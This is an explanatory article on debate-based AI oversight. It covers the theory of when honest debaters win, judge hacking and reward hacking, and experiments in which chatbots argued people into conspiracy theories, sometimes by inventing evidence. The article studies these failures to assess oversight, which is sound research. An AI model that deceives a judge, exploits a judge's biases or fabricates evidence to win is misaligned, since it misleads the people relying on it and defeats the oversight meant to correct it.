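# What AI persuasion toward falsehood implies for oversight by debate

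## What is debate-based oversight, and what does it assume?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which side wins. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods by which a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable AI system.

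Debate-based oversight depends on the assumption that a capable opponent can expose a false answer more easily than its advocate can defend it. Researchers have stated this assumption in several ways, and which experiments count as evidence about it depends on the version.

### Why a supervisor may be unable to check the answer

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs. Developers then fit a reward model that predicts their judgements, and train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This needs raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful.

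Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, give the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to establish that such a contract does what the client wanted, and training calls for many judgements of this kind. Suppose, however, that another AI system looks for flaws and points to a few lines of the text. A person can read those lines quickly and decide whether the flaw is real. The machine does the searching and the person does the easier job of assessing what it found. (The example is a favourable one, since the fault sits in one place.)

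A critique can also be wrong. The flaw-finder might attack a sound clause and explain the supposed defect well enough to fool the reader, who then needs help evaluating the critique, and perhaps the reply to it. Irving and colleagues describe this regress of flaws within flaws and present debate as its natural limit, in which the two systems keep answering each other until the judge has enough information to decide.

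### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The rewards are zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its probability of winning.

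The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, for instance: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans toward it. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which would rule out Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Unless Alice can answer that, she loses, because Bob has refuted a decisive-sounding objection with a fact the judge can check.

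The debaters in this exchange follow only the line of argument they think decides the question, so they never compare beaches or average temperatures. This keeps a debate short even when a full treatment of the question would be enormous. For the same reason, a debater needs to expose only one faulty argument to win, even if the opponent made several. Irving and colleagues concede that human judges may find this rule unintuitive, since in competitive debating among people a speaker loses credit for leaving arguments unanswered. They also want the debate to continue until one side has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind. In the example, a judge who stopped on first feeling sure would have chosen Bali or Alaska depending on when that happened.

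### What the judge's verdict does in training

The debaters learn from rewards based on the judge's verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a current form of the game in which a generator solves a mathematics problem and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. One model plays both roles under different prompts. The judge is a weaker model that stays unchanged throughout and votes eight times on each debate. The generator's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training then makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely.

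People can judge in the same position. Because their time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most of the debates. They add that after training, the system can state its answer without a debate. A user may therefore never see an opponent's reply. The user's protection then depends on what the system learned to do from the judge's past verdicts.

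The judge's random errors add noise to this process. Systematic errors are more serious because a model can learn to exploit them, which is called judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, which means learning to score well on a flawed reward signal without doing the intended task. For example, if a judge regularly mistook a confident tone for accuracy, training would reward the confident tone.

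The direction of a judge's error also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In a zero-sum game, however, the reward that a correct generator loses goes to the critic who talked the judge out of the right answer.

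### The central claim and its three versions

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They offer this as a hypothesis and say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

A later paper, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), takes the premise to be that truthful arguments are easier to defend than false ones under adversarial scrutiny. The original wording compares lying with refuting a lie, while this one compares defending a truth with defending a falsehood. The difference matters when the dishonest side attacks. A critic who invents a flaw in a correct answer is lying, and in the original game the other debater gets a turn to refute the lie, as Bob did with the passport. If the judge decides straight after the critique, as in the shortest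 format that Kenton and colleagues use, the only defence of the correct answer is what the generator wrote before the attack.

Both wordings also leave the judge implicit. Liu and colleagues observe that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one, so "refute" has to mean refute to this judge's satisfaction within the length of this debate. Read this way, the claim has at least three versions.

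The **optimal-play version** of the assumption is that honesty wins when both sides play as well as possible. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own), both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. To make this testable, let *W*(*h*, *d*) be the probability that the judge sides with an honest strategy *h* against a dishonest strategy *d*. The optimal-play version holds if some *h* keeps *W*(*h*, *d*) above one half against every *d*. Its support comes mainly from an analogy with complexity theory.

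A dishonest strategy that won at least half its debates against the best honest play would count against this version. A single loss by the honest side would not, since it may have overlooked a good reply. Nobody can observe optimal play in natural language, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers can search debates that the honest side lost for a reply that would have changed the verdict. If they find one, the loss was a failure of skill. Repeated losses where a thorough search finds no such reply would count against the claim. Even if this version is true, it may not hold in practice because, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge, real training reaches only approximately optimal play, and nearly optimal play need not be nearly honest.

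The **accuracy version** is that judges reach the right answer more often with a debate than without one. Experimenters can test this version most directly, by giving similar judges the same questions with and without debates and counting correct verdicts. It is false in a given setting if debate doesn't raise accuracy. It is weaker than the optimal-play version in one respect, because a judge whose accuracy rises from 50% to 60% has gained from debate but still rewards the wrong side four times in ten. The result also depends on the comparison, such as whether judges without a debate answer alone or listen to a single advocate.

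The **persuasiveness version** of the assumption is that making both debaters more persuasive helps the true side more than the false side. This matters because training on verdicts selects for debaters who win them, and each new generation of models may argue better than the last. Experimenters commonly measure persuasiveness by win rate, which is how often a judge picks a debater's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They can test this version by running debates between equally matched opponents at increasing levels of skill. If the judge's accuracy stays flat or falls as skill rises, this version is wrong for that judge and task. Strengthening only the false side and finding that it wins more often would show little, because Irving and colleagues already assume debaters of roughly equal strength and accept that a much stronger liar might escape refutation.

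No version of the claim guarantees the others. The optimal-play version could be true while today's debaters are too weak to find the winning replies, in which case judges' accuracy would not improve. Debate could also help judges now but stop helping once both sides became more persuasive, which would be hard to detect from accuracy figures at a single level of debater skill.

### What researchers compare debate with

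Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system (or a person standing in for one) argues for one answer and no opponent replies. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. They assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and an incorrect one otherwise. The judge may ask questions before deciding. They double the consultant's length limits so the judge sees as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate.

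One objection to assigning sides is that a consultant who must defend an answer it would never have given poorly represents an ordinary AI assistant, and can make debate look good by comparison. In open consultancy, the AI system instead chooses which answer to argue for. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes both this procedure and an open form of debate, in which one debater chooses its side. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main baseline.

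The consultancy baseline depends heavily on whether the consultant is assigned a side or chooses one. With assigned sides, a judge who believes whatever the consultant argues is right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses, and picks the correct answer for 90% of questions, the same judge is right 90% of the time. A debate that brought judges to 80% accuracy would exceed the first baseline but fall short of the second. The assigned version is still informative about an AI system that sets out to deceive, and the open version about one that mostly tries to be correct.

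Experimenters also have to create a gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, ideally one that resembles the gap between a future AI system and its human supervisor. They often use information asymmetry, which means that the debaters can see a text or evidence that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues proposed this as a way to replace "thinks better" with "knows more". In Michael and colleagues' version, the debaters have read a science-fiction story and the judge has not. Each debater may write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the software, so a round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story.

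Hiding a text from the judge creates a real need for help, but Shah and colleagues point out that it leaves the judge's reasoning intact, while future AI systems may also outclass their supervisors in reasoning and persuasiveness. The alternative is to show everyone the same material and use a less capable model or a non-expert as the judge. This captures more of the gap in ability, but the judge may be too weak to follow the arguments, which would make its verdicts a very noisy training signal.

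### Arguing for a false answer and lying

The central claim is about lies, but most experiments are about false answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty in AI models, defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's own belief with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Its working definition of a model's "belief" is the answer the model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. By this definition, a model that reports a mistaken belief is inaccurate but honest. A model lies if it argues for a true answer that it believes is false, intending the listener to accept it.

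*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to debate. Experimenters who assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one know which answer is false, but they don't necessarily know what either debater believes. If the debater on the false side is convinced of its answer, it might argue as well as its opponent, and the asymmetry the claim relies on could disappear.

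Assigning debaters their sides makes results harder to interpret in two ways. First, in the game Irving and colleagues intend, both debaters choose their answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. Experiments assign sides to test whether an honest player can beat a liar. Second, developers have trained current models to be truthful, so a model may defend an assigned falsehood half-heartedly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, added a rule requiring a consistent line of argument because they expected debaters otherwise to drift toward a shared position. A win for the true side against a reluctant opponent is weak evidence that it would beat a determined one.

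Debate is also limited by what the debaters know. If one model plays both sides, the two debaters are likely to share its mistakes, and neither will refute a falsehood that both believe. An opponent can expose an answer that departs from the system's best knowledge, but errors in that knowledge may go unchallenged.

### Why persuasion research matters here

One worry Irving and colleagues raise about debate is that training a superhuman AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous, because it resembles training for deception. They answer that the opponent has every incentive to point out the deception. Persuasion research mostly studies this danger without an opponent. An experimenter measures how far a single persuader moves people's beliefs, a set-up close to consultancy. Such a study can show how easily a skilled persuader gets people to accept a falsehood. Debate's central claim compares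 that with how hard it is to refute the falsehood in front of the same audience, and testing it requires an experiment in which someone answers back.

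## When does theory say the honest debater wins?

The optimal-play version of the central claim is about ideal debaters, so researchers have studied it mainly with proofs. They replace the human judge with a simple procedure, specify what the debaters may say, and work out who wins if both play perfectly. The results favour the honest debater, under conditions that real debates may not meet. Persuasion particularly threatens the condition that the judge correctly decides the small point where the debate ends.

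### Checking a proof and judging a debate

Irving and colleagues take their argument from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Theorists usually treat such procedures as feasible. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time procedure can answer unaided. NP contains those for which such a procedure can check a proof that the answer is yes, even if finding the proof would take far too long. A completed sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to produce.

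Let *H* be a polynomial-time judge that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements, then accepts or rejects. *H* can decide harder questions when the debaters have more turns.

| Who speaks | The answer is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *H* accepts *q* | P |
| One advocate, once | some statement *x* makes *H* accept | NP |
| An advocate, then a critic | some *x* makes *H* accept whatever the critic replies | Σ₂P |
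| Both in turn, with the number of turns growing polynomially with the question | the advocate has a winning statement at each turn, whatever the critic replies | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single advocate who hands over one proof, the same kind of judge can settle only problems in NP. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it also includes much harder problems, although nobody has proved this. One problem believed to be harder is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the game has a turn limit.

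Debate gains this power because it forces a debater to support every lie with a smaller lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes are in a range. There are six primes between 0 and 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven.

1. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. To reach seven she has to overstate somewhere, so she says four in 0–7 and three in 8–15. Bob disputes 8–15, which has only two.
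2. Alice splits that range and claims one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15. Bob disputes 12–15, where the only prime is 13.
3. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes 14–15.
4. She says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15, and the judge finds that it equals 3 × 5.

The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one. Each further halving doubles the range a debate can cover, so twenty halvings cover about a million numbers. If Alice had answered six and counted correctly throughout, Bob would have had no false count to dispute.

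The debates Alice and Bob could have had form a tree that branches wherever Bob chooses a half. They followed one path through it, and the judge checked only the end. Alice's win on that path is evidence about the whole tree because Bob picked the path most damaging to her. If he had picked badly, her win would have been weak evidence.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes optimal play, which includes finding the flaw. Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, and if the range is very large, he may have to do an enormous count himself. Irving and colleagues allow both debaters unlimited computing power, so in their model he always can. A real debater might know that an argument is wrong somewhere without being able to say where.

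The proof also assumes that the judge enforces the rules up to the last step and judges that step correctly. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate, but they don't claim that people are above that threshold. Seven years later, Shah and colleagues still named this uncertainty as a key reason to run experiments with human judges.

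A judge above the threshold doesn't have to understand everything in the debate. Suppose both debaters accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. If Alice then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never met these terms can see that she is wrong. She can't go back and reject an earlier line, because she has said that this one is the first mistake. But Irving and colleagues also ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They raise the case of a liar who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, so that the reply depends on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

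### The pixel experiment

In 2018 language models could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick pixels that suited its false digit. Both debaters chose their moves with a search that simulated 10,000 continuations per move and used the judge to score them.

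The honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The experimenters played a game for each of the nine possible wrong digits and counted the image as lost if any of the nine lies succeeded, so these rates are more impressive than the same rates would be for a single two-way choice. The result depended on the liar naming its digit in advance. When the liar could change its target during the game and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

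The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits. A liar could fairly easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't rule out an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke. The experiment supports the idea that selected evidence can help a weak judge even when a liar is selecting too. It doesn't test the effect of eloquence, since a pixel is equally convincing whoever reveals it.

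### When debaters can only show evidence

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a general model. In a "feature debate", the world is a list of features, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, with *N* turns each. They may choose which features to reveal but may not lie about them, on the reasoning that a judge who can check a feature would punish a false report. The judge starts with correct probabilities, updates them correctly on each feature, and favours the answer closer to its final estimate. The judge's only error is ignoring the debaters' reasons for choosing what they show.

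If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the honest debater can reveal all of them without help and therefore wins. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible.

The claim "all 100 parts of this machine are sound" shows how this happens. Suppose the judge initially thinks each part is as likely to be sound as not. The honest debater can refute the claim by revealing one unsound part, but has to reveal all 100 parts to prove it. After seeing 99 sound parts, the judge still gives the claim a probability of only one half, because the last part is as likely to be unsound as sound. So when the claim is true, the opponent can win any debate too short to reveal every part by spending its turns on irrelevant features. Kovařík and Carey call this an unfair question because one side needs a more complex argument than the other.

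Much of the unfairness comes from the judge. If it expected each part to be sound with 99% probability, 32 sound parts would be enough to raise its estimate above one half. A judge that wondered why the opponent never produced an unsound part could accept the claim almost immediately. In Irving and colleagues' game, the critic must name the faulty part, so a single check decides the debate whichever side is right.

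The claim "most of the 100 parts are sound" poses a different kind of problem. Kovařík and Carey don't discuss this claim, but their rules apply to it directly. Suppose that 60 parts are sound and 40 are not, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater shows ten sound parts and its opponent shows ten unsound ones. If only 40 parts had been sound, the judge would have seen the same evidence. In both cases the judge would put the probability of a sound majority at about 46%, so it would be wrong in one of them. With 60 sound parts, the honest debater would pull ahead only on its 42nd turn, after the opponent had run out of unsound parts to show.

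The judge goes wrong here because it can't see how much evidence each side has left. Kovařík and Carey prove this for debates where every feature is independent evidence for or against a claim. The judge's error in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, which makes separate pieces of evidence add up) equals the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides have not yet shown.

Debaters could quickly settle the claim that most parts are sound if they could make claims about groups of parts. Alice could say that 31 of the first fifty parts are sound and 29 of the other fifty. An opponent who knew this was false would dispute the count for one half, which Alice would then split in the same way. After seven halvings, they would reach a single part for the judge to inspect. Kovařík and Carey suggest that such high-level claims, which bind a debater to their consequences, may be critical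 to debate's success.

Feature debates can also be unstable. For example, the question might be whether the number of unsound parts is odd, with a judge who expects nearly all parts to be sound. Every unsound part that a debater reveals then flips the judge's answer, because the judge is confident each time that no more are coming. The judge therefore sides with whoever revealed one last. Kovařík and Carey conclude from cases like this that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak greatly changes their rewards, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

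### Competition between interested parties

Decades earlier, the economists Milgrom and Roberts had studied a closely related problem in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They asked when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who want a particular decision. The parties in their model can withhold information but can't state anything false, because others can verify their claims.

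With a sophisticated decision-maker, one interested party may be enough to bring out the truth. Suppose a buyer knows that the seller wants a high price, and treats silence about quality as bad news. A seller with the best product will prove its quality. A seller with the next best will do the same, to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on down the scale. The judge in a feature debate fails to make this inference from silence.

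A naive buyer takes each report at face value. Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can make up for this lack of scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever the decision is about to go wrong, someone who would gain from the right decision has the facts to correct it. Debate's zero-sum rewards create this opposition. However, the parties in their model can report everything they know, while a debater whose argument has 100 sound parts can't present them all in fifty turns.

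Verification matters even more than the number of turns. If a party could invent the fact it needed, the judge would see only two conflicting assertions, even if the other side's was true. Verification only partly prevents this in natural-language debates. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a story, as it did in the experiments of Michael and colleagues, but it can't confirm the debater's interpretation of the quotation.

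### How much work honesty takes

A theorem that requires the honest debater to have unlimited computing power is of little use for training real systems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that requirement for a narrower set of tasks. In its protocols, the honest debater needs to do only a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the task.

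"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time and whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle is also the reason the paper uses two debaters. When a task has an exact mathematical definition, a classic theorem allows a judge to verify anything in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover. The theorem fails when the task includes calls to a black box, but competition between two provers makes efficient verification possible again.

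In the simplest protocol, one debater carries out the task and writes down every step, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A excludes a study and states that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it with probability 3/4. Debater B objects. Human raters then look at that study, without having to read the rest of the review, and A wins if the share who agree about the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

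Real raters disagree, so a further theorem covers noisy judgments. The number of judgments grows with *K*², where *K* measures how much small shifts in the raters' probabilities change the final answer. If *K* stays fixed as tasks get longer, so does the number of judgments, but with the published protocol's constants and *K* = 1, one disputed step would take roughly 20 million ratings. The honest side also wins a single run with probability only 3/5, which the designers can raise by repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome.

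The protocols need a written record of the task that a person could check in full, given enough time. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when an AI system's reasoning has no such record.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and transcript together, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. It proves that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

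The method again depends on one debater pointing to an error. Alice records the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the address of one result he disputes. For a computation with *s* operations, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn the address and three more to check the result against its two inputs. That is 23 bits for about a million operations and 43 for about a trillion. This reduces only the judge's work, since Alice still has to record every result. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a known rule without error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems the cases where the debaters have limited computing power, the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, or the debate has to draw on human values.

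### When the honest side cannot find the flaw

An honest debater can't point to an error that a liar has hidden too well, as in an obfuscated argument. The debater can still pick a part of the argument at random and hope it contains the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out which arguments this method can test.

An "all" claim is the hardest to test with a random check. If Alice says that all 100 parts are sound and one is not, checking one part at random finds the flaw with probability 1/100. A "most" claim with a comfortable margin is much easier to test. Li and colleagues imagine that Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that two-thirds of published papers support it. If at most half do, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counted as supportive. Checking one of the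 papers she counted, chosen at random, therefore catches her with probability at least 1/4.

If Alice claims that only 50 of 99 papers support her conclusion, a single misdescribed paper would overturn it. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. Li and colleagues defend this rule by saying that an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step shouldn't depend on each step being right.

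Debate takes more work when claims rest on other claims. With three levels of majority claims like Alice's, the guaranteed minimum chance of catching a lie in one debate falls to 1/64, so the debate has to run many times. This is still far less work than checking all 970,299 items at the bottom of a three-level argument with 99 parts at each branch. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better.

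*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs protocols with a single prover and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, one version works for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong.

### A judge who can be charmed

These proofs fix the judge's behavior before either debater speaks. The 2018 theorem shows that a suitable judge exists for every problem in PSPACE, and the designer is free to choose that judge. The theorem guarantees nothing about a judge who already has their own habits. Kovařík and Carey assume a judge with accurate starting beliefs and leave biased and manipulated judges to future work.

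The oracle model removes the problem by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. Suppose the raters in the caffeine example approve of a study because it is confidently written. The study is then sound in the model, and a debater counts as honest if it predicts the raters' approval. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible and leave open whether their results hold if the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

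One weakness in the judge would be enough to ruin the debate about primes. Suppose the judge is right about every number from 0 to 15, except that an eloquent debater can convince them that 15 is prime. Alice claims there are seven primes, when there are six, and arranges her counts so that the only false ones lead to 15. Bob has to follow them there, and he loses when Alice convinces the judge that 15 is prime. If Alice gives the correct answer instead, Bob can steer the debate to 15 and win by insisting that it is prime. The liar wins every time because perfect debaters always find the one number on which the judge can be misled.

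Zhang and colleagues allow for a fallible human in a protocol where a person questions a single AI system and checks the details it supplies. They can keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, whatever the system says, but they need upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Mathematics can sometimes supply the first limit, for instance when the person checks a randomly chosen requirement. Only experiments can establish how often a skilled speaker can make the person misjudge what they are checking.

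## How well do AI systems argue people into false beliefs when no one answers back?

One-sided persuasion studies, in which no opponent replies, measure the risk that a skilled speaker will talk the judge into a mistake, which the proofs assume away. They also provide a baseline for the central claim. If people already resist false conclusions much better than true ones, the honest debater begins with an advantage; otherwise, the advantage has to come from the opponent's replies.

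Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, give reasons why either truth or falsehood might have the advantage. Someone defending a true claim usually has more and better evidence, and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. But a persuader willing to lie can use any true evidence that suits its case and invent the rest.

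### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that confidence could rise or fall. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating the theory again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so persuading someone of a theory usually meant persuading them of a falsehood.

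The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to stop refusing requests. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to argue only with accurate information. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards. In all but the third, the instructions let the chatbot make up evidence, whichever side it argued.

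| Model | Average shift toward the theory (points) | Average shift away from it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

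In the first two experiments, the AI moved people toward the conspiracy theories about as far as it moved them away, and chance could easily explain the difference. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok moved people somewhat further toward the theories than away from them, and Gemini did the opposite. The researchers therefore found no consistent advantage for truth when the persuader was free to lie. Standard safeguards did little to prevent the lying, since ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

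Participants didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse information. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories at 4.11 on a five-point strength scale and the arguments against them at 3.84. They also found the chatbot that promoted the theory more collaborative. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because it agreed with a suspicion the participant already had, while the other had to contradict it.

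Using undecided participants makes the two directions comparable, but it leaves out people with firm views. It also probably makes both effects larger than they would be among people who had thought hard about the question.

### Where truth did better

The averages don't show that arguments for a conspiracy theory tended to persuade many people a little, while arguments against it tended to persuade fewer people a lot. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, but it recurred in the fourth experiment. It would help a judge who starts out firmly mistaken and needs a large shift to reach the right verdict. An undecided judge is less well protected, because a small shift can be enough to lead to the wrong verdict.

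Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect in favour of the theories by about two-thirds and left its effect against them almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations where the model didn't follow its instruction to promote a theory. This happened in about 15% of the conversations with that instruction, and the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to lay out the facts. In the rest, it still had only 64% of the unrestricted model's effect.

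The restricted chatbot was in much the same position as the parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model, who can withhold facts but can't invent them. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. An opponent who checked its claims one at a time would have found few to reject, so the opponent would have had to explain what the chatbot had left out.

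GPT-5.2 gave the most lopsided result. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. The model argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. This is good news about what developers can train a model to do, but it is weak evidence for the central claim about how hard it is to defend a falsehood, because the model usually didn't try.

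The experiments also included something close to a refutation. After talking to a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false information, then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below.

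These corrections show that people can give up a false belief soon after acquiring it. But the second chatbot had advantages that a debater would lack. It had the first chatbot's secret instructions, it spoke to people who had just read that they had probably encountered false claims, and the first chatbot couldn't reply.

Truth also had an advantage in what participants were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by less than nine points with any of the four models. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they say publicly than what they privately believe. A judge who has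 to answer for a verdict might be similarly careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

A 13-point shift in average belief doesn't show how many people would give a different answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured answers directly, in a design close to consultancy with assigned sides. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. On each question, a persuader tried to steer them toward one option in a live chat. The researchers assigned the right or wrong option at random, and the persuader knew which it was. The quiz takers knew that their chat partner might be a person or an AI system, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

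The first experiment compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with humans who were paid for successfully persuading quiz takers. The quiz covered trivia, illusions and forecasting. A follow-up tested the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. Some quiz takers answered without a persuader.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when steered right | Accuracy when steered wrong |
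|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Averaging accuracy across the two kinds of question gives a judge's accuracy in assigned-side consultancy. With Claude, that accuracy is about 69%, slightly lower than when quiz takers answered alone. Listening to Claude would have improved accuracy only if it had argued for the right answer on more than about 55% of the questions, assuming quiz takers still responded to it in the same way. For DeepSeek, the threshold is about 68%.

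People's accuracy was 4.4 points higher with Claude than with human persuaders when the persuader steered them toward right answers, and 7.3 points lower when it steered them toward wrong ones. With one speaker, greater persuasiveness therefore did not favor the truth, although the persuasiveness version of the central claim is about debates where both sides become more persuasive.

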